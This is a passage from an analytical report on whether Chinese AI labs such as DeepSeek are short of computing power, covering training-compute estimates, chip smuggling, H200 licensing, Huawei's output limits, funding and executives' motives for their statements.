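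By these estimates, the largest of these Chinese runs used less than a quarter of the compute used to train Grok-3 more than a year earlier. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI's trend line projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Epoch AI fitted trends to 109 language models and found that compute for the largest Chinese models grew by a factor of 2.9 a year from late 2021 to January 2025, against 4.8 for models from elsewhere. A different choice of trend line narrows the difference to 3.5 against 4.3, and the data may miss more Chinese models than foreign ones. By April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically. It guessed, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute had hardly changed.

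These figures are good evidence that Chinese models are smaller in the sense that matters for compute, but weaker evidence of why. Between V3 and V4-Pro, DeepSeek more than doubled its models' total parameters, from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion, but raised the active ones by only a third. Extra inactive parameters use memory but add very little computation. A lab short of processing power would design a model that way, but so would a lab that wanted a model that was cheap to run.

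*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a range of chip efficiencies for Chinese labs, the middle of which is about a quarter of theoretical speed. At a quarter of theoretical speed, 20,000 H100s would finish a run the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about three weeks. A run ten times as large would take seven months, during which DeepSeek could do nothing else with the chips.

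Experiments take far more compute than the final training run. Denain and Wu used the listing documents of Zhipu and MiniMax to work out what share of their research compute went into the final runs of released models. At Zhipu, those runs took about 12 per cent of the $216 million spent on research compute over a year. If DeepSeek works in similar proportions, developing V4-Pro would have occupied 20,000 H100s for about six months. DeepSeek had far fewer until shortly before the model came out. This fits Liang's complaint that he could force a very large run through but couldn't do the research beforehand.

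One result in the same documents doesn't fit a shortage of compute for experiments. A lab short of compute would probably cut experiments before final training runs, so final runs should take a larger share of its budget than at a rich lab. Zhipu's share was 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. MiniMax's share was higher, at 23 per cent, but a single video model accounts for much of that. A high share also needn't mean a shortage, because a lab that copies others' methods can skip experiments. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it is weak evidence either way.

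LongCat is evidence that Chinese companies can train large models, contrary to some claims. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it used more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips to train it. Cunningham infers from the chips' small memory that they were in the same class as Huawei's Ascend 910B. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, they would match about 17,000 H100s, nearly as much computing power as DeepSeek's whole stock in May. Several Chinese companies, including Meituan, can evidently carry out training runs of 10²⁵ operations.

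### Prices, rationing and late releases

DeepSeek gave the plainest evidence of rationing. When it previewed V4 in April 2026, it admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. It also told customers that the model's future price would depend on how fast Huawei could produce Ascend 950 systems, China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened* reports. A company has little to gain from telling customers it can't serve them, so the admission is probably true.

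The launch prices also suggest a shortage. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) lists V4-Pro at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, and the smaller V4-Flash at $0.14 and $0.28. V4-Pro was therefore about twelve times as expensive, although it needs less than four times as much computation per token and has less than six times as many parameters to hold in memory. The extra charge seems meant to discourage customers from using the larger model.

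Liang told his investors in May that DeepSeek had set a high price on one model for fear of too much demand, then cut it to a quarter. He was probably talking about V4-Pro, which had come out a month earlier. After such a cut, V4-Pro would cost about three times as much as V4-Flash, which roughly matches the difference in computation between them. Huawei's new systems weren't due until the second half of the year, so either the Nvidia machines that arrived in the spring had eased the shortage or demand had been weaker than DeepSeek feared. The high price is evidence of a shortage in April, though the cut suggests that this one didn't last long.

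Working from estimated revenue and published prices, Cunningham estimates that customers of DeepSeek's paid services use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The 16,000 Ascend chips that Huawei had allotted to DeepSeek could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash model, but 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran only V4-Pro. DeepSeek could therefore probably serve all its paying customers if most of them chose V4-Flash, but users of its free chatbot would add to the demand.

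Late releases are the weakest of the signs. V4 appeared 16 months after V3, and every DeepSeek model in between used V3's design, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. At the end of July, V4-Flash had an official version but V4-Pro was still a preview. A chip shortage could explain both delays, but V4 also has a new method for handling long texts, and new designs take time to get right on any hardware. Lau did blame chips when he warned of a delay to Tencent's next model, but that was a forecast.

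Rationing isn't unique to China either. The Decoder's headline refers to rivals of DeepSeek that were raising prices and capping usage as demand grew for agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots. US labs also say they are short of compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In November 2026 Epoch AI still said demand for AI chips was outstripping supply.

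A lab can thus quadruple its compute in a year and still turn customers away if demand grows faster. By Liang's account, DeepSeek more than doubled its stock of compute in about two months. Rationing shows that a lab has too few chips to meet demand at the price it charges, but not that export controls are the reason, because labs that don't face them ration too. Smuggling is better evidence of the controls' effect, since US labs have no need to buy smuggled chips.

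### What buyers pay smugglers

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be roughly a third of the country's compute and about as much as xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to get this figure. The first starts with the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

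Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China, though they state in the indictment only that $510 million worth arrived there. In the second, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia inspected the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 that may or may not be in China.

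ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is not independent confirmation, because both estimates build on a model by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Trade statistics are a better check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Honest mistakes in customs forms can also produce mismatches, though this one is large.

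Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, now accepts that its chips are being smuggled. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This confirms that the trade exists, but not that it is as large as Epoch AI thinks. The admission was awkward for Nvidia because senators of both parties were questioning him about its sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written testimony, Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

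Smuggled chips can cost Chinese buyers 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, according to Epoch AI, and one dealer sold about $50 million worth for $103 million. Buyers would not pay that much if they could get the chips at the maker's price, especially since Nvidia won't service smuggled ones.

The grey market also seems to have responded to US export controls. Smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China between April and July 2025, while the US was blocking sales of the H20, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall after the US relented in July. This is about the closest the evidence comes to testing whether export controls cause a shortage, but it covers only a few months, and Nvidia's new B200 was reaching smugglers in the same period, which would have raised sales anyway.

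It is harder to say how many smuggled chips reached the leading labs. The buyer in one $120 million order, for example, was a maker of electrical appliances. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that US officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. DeepSeek named its chips in the V3 report but not in the V4 report. That is suspicious, but DeepSeek might have other reasons to keep quiet about its suppliers. If the officials are right, DeepSeek's legal supply was too small for its plans, and its actual supply was larger than the rules allow.

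### Renting chips abroad

Rental is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's estimate. It comes mainly from data centres in Southeast Asia, above all a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in the region. ChinaTalk added an allowance for undiscovered deals. It also asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers, but none would say.

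Chinese labs can probably use these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over such distances. During training, chips exchange results mostly with each other inside the same data centre, and engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen only need to send in the data and instructions. Lau's reaction to the US rule of November 2026 also suggests they can, since he expected the loss of overseas compute to hurt Tencent's training.

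Some of this rental would exist without any shortage, because ByteDance has hundreds of millions of users outside China and would want data centres near them. But the overseas sites have Nvidia's most advanced chips, which Chinese companies can't legally install at home, so at least part of the demand comes from the controls.

Until November, a Chinese lab with enough money could legally get around much of its compute shortage at home by renting abroad. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes about a million from such rentals, which the United States has since moved to restrict.

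## Is the limit US rules, Chinese rules, factory output or money?

When Liang named bans on chip shipments as DeepSeek's problem in July 2024, he almost certainly meant American bans. By late 2026 the same complaint could have four causes, and only the first is properly called an embargo. US law kept Nvidia's newest chips out of China, Beijing was holding up an older Nvidia chip that Washington had licensed, Huawei couldn't make enough replacements, and some labs couldn't have paid for the chips they wanted.

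### What US law keeps out

Since January 2026 the United States has considered licences for chips that score below 21,000 on its index of processing performance. The index multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, but its newer Blackwell generation is far above the limit. Epoch AI puts Blackwell's B300 at 13,500 trillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, which gives a score of 54,000.

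Liang wanted these chips most, and buying them would have broken US law even with Chinese approval. Chinese buyers can still find such chips. Mainland dealers were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a Blackwell server in October 2026, according to AsiaOne.

US rules also limit what Chinese companies can rent abroad and what Chinese factories can make, so they contribute to the shortage beyond restricting chip imports.

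### What happened to the licensed H200s

The H200 is different because, from May 2026, about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy it. But in mid-July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

That month Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The Information reported, according to AsiaOne, that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent each had US clearance to buy up to 100,000. If the other buyers were cleared for as many, Beijing would be approving at most a fifth of the about one million chips that Washington had allowed.

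The officials also wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. Beijing evidently agreed with the labs that Chinese chips were weakest in training.

Deliveries began in August and stayed small. By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and a few more had come through intermediaries. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

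Beijing is the main reason for the small deliveries, as Nvidia has told its investors. Why Nvidia stopped shipping altogether is less clear. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said in November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. Its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). Customers who can't import chips they have already bought would have little reason to order more, but a change in American policy could have had the same result.

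The widely reported figure of 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong in November doesn't fit the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts. That would be $4,000 a chip, which is far too low. Even at $20,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000. Earlier sales can't explain much of the difference, because Kessler had said in July that very few chips had reached Hong Kong. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the stored chips as sold, some may have come from other sellers, or the two unnamed people who gave Reuters the figure may have been wrong.

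Either way, the quantity is large for China. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so 600,000 of them would equal about two thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026. A stockpile of 120,000 would be six times what DeepSeek had in May.

### How much can Huawei make?

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Nvidia's chips are on average more than six times as powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would then be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent across Epoch AI's range of estimates.

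The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers stack memory chips on top of one another and place the stacks right beside the processor. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI worked out how many Ascends Huawei could build from each source of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
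|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Fewer than one chip in six contains Chinese HBM. Half the chips have no HBM, so they are suited mainly to the first stage of inference, when a model processes the prompt. Many of the rest depend on the more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before US controls on this memory took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects those stacks to run out this year.

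Huawei may therefore find it hard to keep up its 2026 output. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. Adding ten times as much smuggled HBM would raise that share to only about 11 per cent.

This forecast agrees with Liang, who expected production to be the problem through 2028 but was more hopeful about later years. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario partly supports that hope. If China expands its memory production very fast, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but at least 600 times what DeepSeek had in May 2026. Chinese labs could therefore have enough chips for much larger models long before Huawei catches up with Nvidia.

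A lab's supply also depends on how Huawei divides its output. The 16,000 Ascend 950s it allotted to DeepSeek are only about 1 per cent of the chips it expects to make this year. Other Chinese designers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, add to the national supply, so the 4 per cent figure understates what China can make. But these designers also need HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that as they grow, Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028. Alibaba's plan to rely on its own chips presumably depends on the same scarce memory.

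More chips wouldn't solve every problem. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips.

US rules are partly responsible for the low output. They keep the most advanced lithography machines from SMIC, the company that makes most of Huawei's new processors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the one Nvidia uses for its latest chips. If Washington lifted these rules, Chinese factories would still need years to install the machines and learn to use them well. Foreign memory chips would help much sooner, if their makers had any to spare.

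### Is DeepSeek short of money?

Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but he told investors in 2026 that the whole funding round couldn't pay for a model as large as the biggest American ones. The two statements seem to conflict, though serving customers and training a huge model need money in different ways.

According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek prices its paid service so that a newly bought machine earns back its cost in about ten months. Liang thought an Nvidia chip could last five years for accounting purposes and a Huawei chip three at most. At that rate, a machine that works for five years would take in six times its price, before electricity and other running costs. He said money in the bank would earn about 2 per cent.

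With returns like that, DeepSeek should have no trouble financing chips for its service, as long as customers keep them in use. It also didn't seem to need cash urgently in July, when Liang paused a second funding round after the leak.

Training is harder to finance because a model earns nothing until it is finished and may turn out badly. Liang said that American labs spend most of their money on compute, and that even pay packages of $100 million are a small part of the total.

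### How much do the two countries spend?

Some Chinese companies have plenty of money and others have very little. The table converts their figures at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Company | Money raised or spent | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Hong Kong listing, January 2026 | $0.56 billion |
| Moonshot | Funding round, May 2026 | $2 billion |
| DeepSeek | First outside funding round, 2026 | $7.4 billion |
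| Alibaba | Capital expenditure, April to September 2026 | $17.5 billion |
| Tencent | Capital expenditure, January to September 2026 | $24.6 billion |

Nvidia's data-centre sales were $75.2 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, according to chinaaidispatch, and almost none of that came from China. Tencent's capital expenditure in the first three months of 2026 was about $4.7 billion, including land and offices. Nvidia's figure covers sales worldwide, but US companies are its largest customers.

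In Momentum Works' translation, an investor at Liang's meeting said leading AI companies abroad might each invest on the scale of $100 billion. The investor didn't specify a period, but if they meant per year, Tencent was spending at about half that rate by the third quarter of 2026.

The largest companies have money for the chips they can get. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with US rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These were orders, not deliveries, and Beijing had banned a similar card in May, but companies short of money would hardly have placed them.

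For the start-ups, by contrast, money is a limit. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong the same week as Zhipu and raised a similar sum. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute alone in 2024, more than four times what the two listings raised together. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Zhipu and MiniMax could not have matched that spending.

Investors began putting in more money within months. In May, chinaaidispatch reported that three Chinese AI companies had raised more than $10 billion in three days, and Moonshot's new backers included state funds. A lab that couldn't afford many chips in January might therefore have had the money by summer, but few chips were available by then.

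### What a much larger model would take

Liang's target of 800 billion active parameters can be checked with the rule that training takes six operations per active parameter and token. The number of tokens has to be assumed. With 30 trillion, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the sum is:

6 × 800 billion × 30 trillion = 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations

If DeepSeek's 20,000 "H-equivalents" are H100s and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate they would finish the run in about 208 days and could train DeepSeek's V3 in about five days.

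| | DeepSeek V3 | The larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 800 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.44 × 10²⁶ |
| Days on 20,000 H100s at 40 per cent of theoretical speed | about 5 | about 208 |
| Days at 25 per cent | about 8 | about 333 |

The assumed speed is a little optimistic. DeepSeek's own figure for V3 comes to nearly six days on the same number of chips, and at that pace the larger run would take about 255 days. The calculation also assumes that no chip fails and the model would fit in memory.

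Liang estimated that he needed 200,000 Ascend 950s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. That would be enough to train the model in a reasonable time, roughly six weeks instead of seven months.

The final run is also only part of the work. At Zhipu, final runs took about 12 per cent of research compute. If the same were true here, the whole project would take 20,000 H100s almost five years. That estimate is probably too high, since labs do most of their experiments on small models, and those experiments don't need more compute when the final model grows. But even if experiments used only as much compute as the final run, the project would take well over a year.

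The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is trained to favor what led to the better ones. Roughly two of the formula's six operations come from running the model and four from adjusting it, so writing a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one. But a model writes one token at a time, which uses chips less efficiently, and a single attempt can run to thousands of tokens.

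DeepSeek would still have to serve the model. Each token would need about 16 times as much computation as it does with V4-Pro, and DeepSeek already lacked the chips to offer V4-Pro widely when it came out. Liang told the investors that even if DeepSeek could build such a model, it couldn't afford to use it.

### How a chip shortage becomes a money shortage

Whether 50 billion yuan is enough for the larger model depends heavily on chip prices. In late October 2026 a mainland dealer was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or about 750,000 yuan per chip. This was roughly three times the price a year earlier. A university paid less that month, 437,350 yuan each for two H200 cards, according to EconoTimes.

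| Price used | Yuan per H200 | Cost of 100,000 H200s | Share of DeepSeek's funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server quote, late 2025 | about 250,000 | 25 billion yuan | half |
| University purchase, October 2026 | 437,350 | 44 billion yuan | almost nine tenths |
| Server quote, October 2026 | about 750,000 | 75 billion yuan | one and a half times |

At the 2025 price, DeepSeek could have bought enough chips for the training run and had half its money left. At the 2026 quote it couldn't have bought them with the whole round. Liang was speaking in May, when the price was probably somewhere in between, and he may have been including the cost of research and of serving the model. His claim is plausible on those terms. But much of the lack of money he described comes from the price of chips, which export controls help to push up. (Memory prices also rose steeply in 2026, so the controls don't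 explain the whole increase.)

Buying Chinese chips doesn't avoid the extra cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's chip is therefore much better value for inference than for training, because bandwidth often matters more for inference.

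Higher prices also slow a lab's growth. If a machine costs twice as much and earns the same, it takes 20 months to pay for itself instead of 10, which delays the lab's next purchase out of revenue. At three times the price it takes 30 months, which leaves only six months of profit from a Huawei chip that lasts three years.

A lab with too few chips also has less to sell, which can make investors less willing to fund it. Liang thought DeepSeek could cover all its costs, including research, with about $1 billion a year from its AI services, but he expected only several hundred million dollars, even if he could buy more chips. The effect on DeepSeek's fundraising has been small so far. Investors valued the company at about $54 billion before the round, according to Sinocism, despite its modest sales. The effect is probably larger for start-ups with less famous models.

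### Which limit matters most?

We can compare the four limits by asking what would happen over the next year if only one of them disappeared.

| Limit removed | Likely effect within a year |
|---|---|
| US ban on Blackwell sales | Possibly very large, but Beijing could block these chips too |
| US restrictions on renting abroad | Chinese companies keep access to as many as 1 million H100-equivalents |
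| Beijing's limits on the H200 | Somewhere between 120,000 and 600,000 stored chips could enter the mainland |
| Huawei's memory shortage | More Ascend chips, useful mainly for inference |
| Start-ups' lack of money | They get a larger share of the chips, but the total hardly changes |

More money would help China as a whole less than easing any of the other limits. It would help a single start-up outbid its competitors, but when the supply of chips is nearly fixed, extra money mostly raises the price. Money would matter much more if the other limits went away, because chips would then be sold in a normal market but the start-ups still couldn't afford them.

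US rules probably reduce Chinese labs' compute the most, since they cover the best chips, rented chips and chipmaking equipment. But the licensed H200s are sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing is keeping them out to protect demand for Chinese chips. Huawei already has enough demand, and its output depends on memory supply, so keeping H200s out won't give the labs more Ascend chips this year. It may encourage Chinese companies to invest in factories, which would help later, but the labs have fewer chips in the meantime.

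## What could the speakers gain or lose by saying it?

A lab leader can blame chips for a weak model, or keep quiet about a chip shortage to avoid worrying customers and officials. Having a motive doesn't make a statement false, but outsiders learn very little from a complaint about a shortage if the speaker would have made it either way.

### Reasons to overstate the shortage

A chip shortage is a convenient excuse for falling behind because it puts the blame outside the company. Lau and Wu had the most obvious use for that excuse in November 2026, when Lau was warning investors that Tencent's next model might be late and Wu was warning them that Alibaba might invest less than planned. Liang also had a lag to explain in May 2026. In 2024 he relied on the excuse less, blaming much of the gap with the United States on Chinese companies' own lack of confidence and originality.

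Lin's public remark about deliveries might have helped his team get more chips, because Qwen and Alibaba's cloud customers were competing for the same ones. There is no evidence that he intended this, and he also risked annoying his employer.

Scarcity also makes good results look better, and DeepSeek has gained more from this than any other lab. Western labs used an estimated 16,000 specialised chips for a leading model, while DeepSeek said it had used 2,000 of them plus some thousands of weaker ones, according to *How China's 'AI heroes' overcame US curbs to stun Silicon Valley*, an article on the University of Technology Sydney's website. Elon Musk and others doubted this, arguing that DeepSeek couldn't admit how many advanced chips it had because of the US restrictions. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* called the suggestion of hidden compute "as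 yet unsubstantiated". US officials have since accused DeepSeek of using smuggled chips.

Liang's count of 20,000 chips is harder to explain this way. He gave it in confidence, so it couldn't impress the public, though it could still have impressed the investors.

Raising money is the most obvious motive for what was said at that meeting, but it can't explain the 2024 remark, because DeepSeek wasn't looking for investors then. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) report in The Information that the company relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth until the spring of 2026.

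Even in 2026, Liang had little need to exaggerate the chip shortage to attract investors. Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) reports that he chose the investors himself and invited most of them. It also reports that one would-be investor paid 5 million yuan to a go-between who claimed to be close to Liang, travelled to Hangzhou three times without meeting him, and finally got the money back. Liang told the investors he chose that he would struggle to find enough chips to spend their money on, which could have put them off.

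DeepSeek had another reason to raise money, which was to keep its researchers and had little to do with chips. Larger companies were poaching them, and ten of the nearly 300 authors named in the V4 report had already left. Staff held share options, but these had no market price until outside investors set one. Liang told the investors that the funding round had greatly reduced the risk of losing his team.

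Some speakers may have hoped for help from the Chinese state, and Liang has had chances to ask for it. In January 2025 he was one of nine people who spoke at a closed-door symposium held by Premier Li Qiang, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*. Four weeks later he attended a meeting of technology executives with President Xi Jinping. Any comments he made about chips at either meeting aren't public.

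DeepSeek did go on to receive state money. TMTPost reports that the national AI fund put about 1 billion yuan into its first funding round, roughly 2 per cent of the total, and that state capital made up 27 per cent of the second. But in May Liang had told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", in Momentum Works' translation. ChinaTalk reads this as a promise to manage DeepSeek's finances carefully, and it doesn't sound like an appeal for subsidies. Tang came closer to such an appeal at AGI-Next, when he said he hoped the government could help free researchers for creative work.

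The labs would also like Washington to relax its chip export rules. *Nvidia CEO Met Chinese Vice-Premier, DeepSeek Founder, FT Says* (Warburton, 2025) summarises a Financial Times report that Jensen Huang met Liang in April 2025, just after the United States restricted the H20, to discuss new chip designs for Chinese customers. When the United States lifted the restriction that summer, most Chinese technology companies saw it as good news (Geopolitechs, *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*).

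Complaining is a poor way to get looser rules, though. An official who restricts chips to slow Chinese AI won't stop on hearing that it has slowed down. A lab that wanted to change that official's mind would do better to claim that the restrictions aren't working.

### Reasons to play it down

A Chinese executive might keep quiet about a compute shortage for fear that US officials would read any complaint as proof that export controls work, and tighten them. That would explain why nobody on the AGI-Next panel mentioned the controls, but none of the speakers appears to have given this reason publicly.

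The evidence of pressure from Chinese politics is better. Beijing wants companies to rely on Chinese chips, so a leader who says those chips fall short implicitly criticises the policy. National pride also matters, as Lin hinted when he called the moderator's question dangerous.

Liang also has to stay on good terms with Huawei. DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, but Huawei could supply only about 16,000 at first and has raised the price, according to Huxiu. In the full transcript, hosted by the finance site Gelonghui, Liang said the 16,000 figure could probably be made public. He evidently saw the Huawei order as the part of DeepSeek's chip supply that he could discuss publicly.

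His ties to the Chinese chip industry have since become closer. JRJ's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) lists Huawei's suppliers SMIC and CXMT among the investors in DeepSeek's second round. Any praise for Chinese chips from DeepSeek after October 2026 therefore comes from a company partly owned by companies that make them.

The listed companies have customers and shareholders to reassure. If Tencent or Alibaba seems to be running out of chips, its cloud business may lose customers. Zhipu had gone public in the week of AGI-Next, which would have been a bad time for Tang to complain about chips.

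| Speaker | Reason to overstate | Reason to understate | Evidence of a motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, 2024 | Credit for efficiency | Self-reliance policy | Little; he wasn't raising money |
| Liang, May 2026 | Money; an excuse for a lag | A higher valuation; supplies from Huawei | Funding round and Huawei order both under way |
| Lin, Qwen | A larger share of Alibaba's chips | Cloud customers' confidence | Qwen staff complained of a shortage in March |
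| Yao, Tencent | Little | Standing with a new employer | None |
| Tang, Zhipu | State support | Share price | Hope for government help; listing that week |
| Yang and Zhang Yutong, Moonshot | Credit for efficiency | Investors' confidence | Both talked up efficiency |
| Lau, Tencent | An excuse for a late model | Investors' confidence | Reassured investors in 2025, warned them in 2026 |
| Wu, Alibaba | An excuse for a smaller budget | Cloud sales | Negative cash flow was another reason to cut |
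| Ren, Huawei | Little | Chip sales; trade talks | Timing and placement of his interview |

### Huawei's contrary message

On 10 June 2025 People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a front-page interview with Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive. "There's actually no need to worry about the chip issue," he said, in the English version quoted in Asia Times' *Huawei chief hasn't a chip worry in the world*. The reporters asked what he thought about when facing so many difficulties, and he said thinking about them was useless (Global Times' *The more open the country, the more it will drive our progress* (2025)).

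*China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* (Lim, 2025) reports that Ren said the United States was overstating Huawei's success, and suggested that the company's chips were still a generation behind. Ren argued that Chinese companies could keep up by stacking chips, or bundling several into one package for higher performance. But this uses more of Huawei's limited output.

US and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in London that day, and export controls had become a major trade issue. China had an obvious interest in seeming not to need American chips. The commentator Jianli Yang, in *Recalibrating China's Tech Nationalism*, argues that a private businessman could not have been given so much space in the paper without approval from the top, probably from Xi himself. Yang is inferring this, but the inference is reasonable for a party newspaper. The state-owned China Daily then reported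 the interview as a sign that US restrictions were speeding up China's technological development (Ma (2025), in *Huawei founder remains optimistic despite US curbs*).

Ren also had commercial reasons for confidence. Huawei sells AI chips, and the controls keep its strongest competitor out of much of the Chinese market. Huawei's chairman has thanked the United States for the controls, according to Tom's Hardware. But Ren told Xi in February 2025 that he had earlier worried about China's lack of advanced chip production. CSIS cites those remarks as a sign of renewed optimism.

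Huawei was still projecting confidence in 2026. In late July, around the time of the DeepSeek leak, its top chip scientist, Liao Heng, predicted in a four-hour interview streamed in China that Nvidia would run into physical limits as it built ever larger chips with more memory. Huawei's alternative, which it calls the Tau Scaling Law, is to move data faster between the parts of a computer system instead of relying on smaller transistors.

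But Liao assumed that Chinese labs were short of compute. According to The Star's *Huawei's top scientist warns of chip limit Nvidia will soon face*, he praised Liang for designing models around limited computing resources, and compared Chinese AI developers to people making the most of a cramped apartment while their neighbours live in a villa. His optimism was about the future of chip design. He and Liang could both be right, since Liang also expected the shortage to ease within about five years.

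### In public and in private

In the few cases where public and private accounts can be compared, the companies sounded more worried about compute in private, the opposite of what exaggeration for the public would suggest. Liang gave much more detail about DeepSeek's lack of compute behind closed doors than he had in 2024. Moonshot's leaders talked about efficiency on stage, while someone who visited its researchers came away convinced of a shortage. Alibaba's management told investors about fast-growing demand, while Qwen's staff complained internally that they were short of compute.

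These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because people are more likely to leak an admission of weakness, which is news, than a private remark that matches the public line. ChinaTalk asks which of Liang's listeners had a reason to undermine his plans.

An audience can influence what people say in private, too. Liang was speaking to people who were about to own part of DeepSeek, and the Qwen staff wanted more chips from the managers they were addressing.

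### What the leak cost Liang

On 23 July 2026, soon after the transcript leaked, Zhang summarised its main points in English for Yicai. Liang's remarks about Nvidia and China's lag drew wide attention on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The remarks were awkward for DeepSeek because Beijing was promoting the idea that Chinese AI companies were rapidly catching up, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek pauses its second fundraising round*. Much of the public still liked the transcript. *Low profile, high AI ambition* (Feng, 2026) attributes its popularity to Liang's emphasis on restraint, which suited a culture that values humility and long-term ambition.

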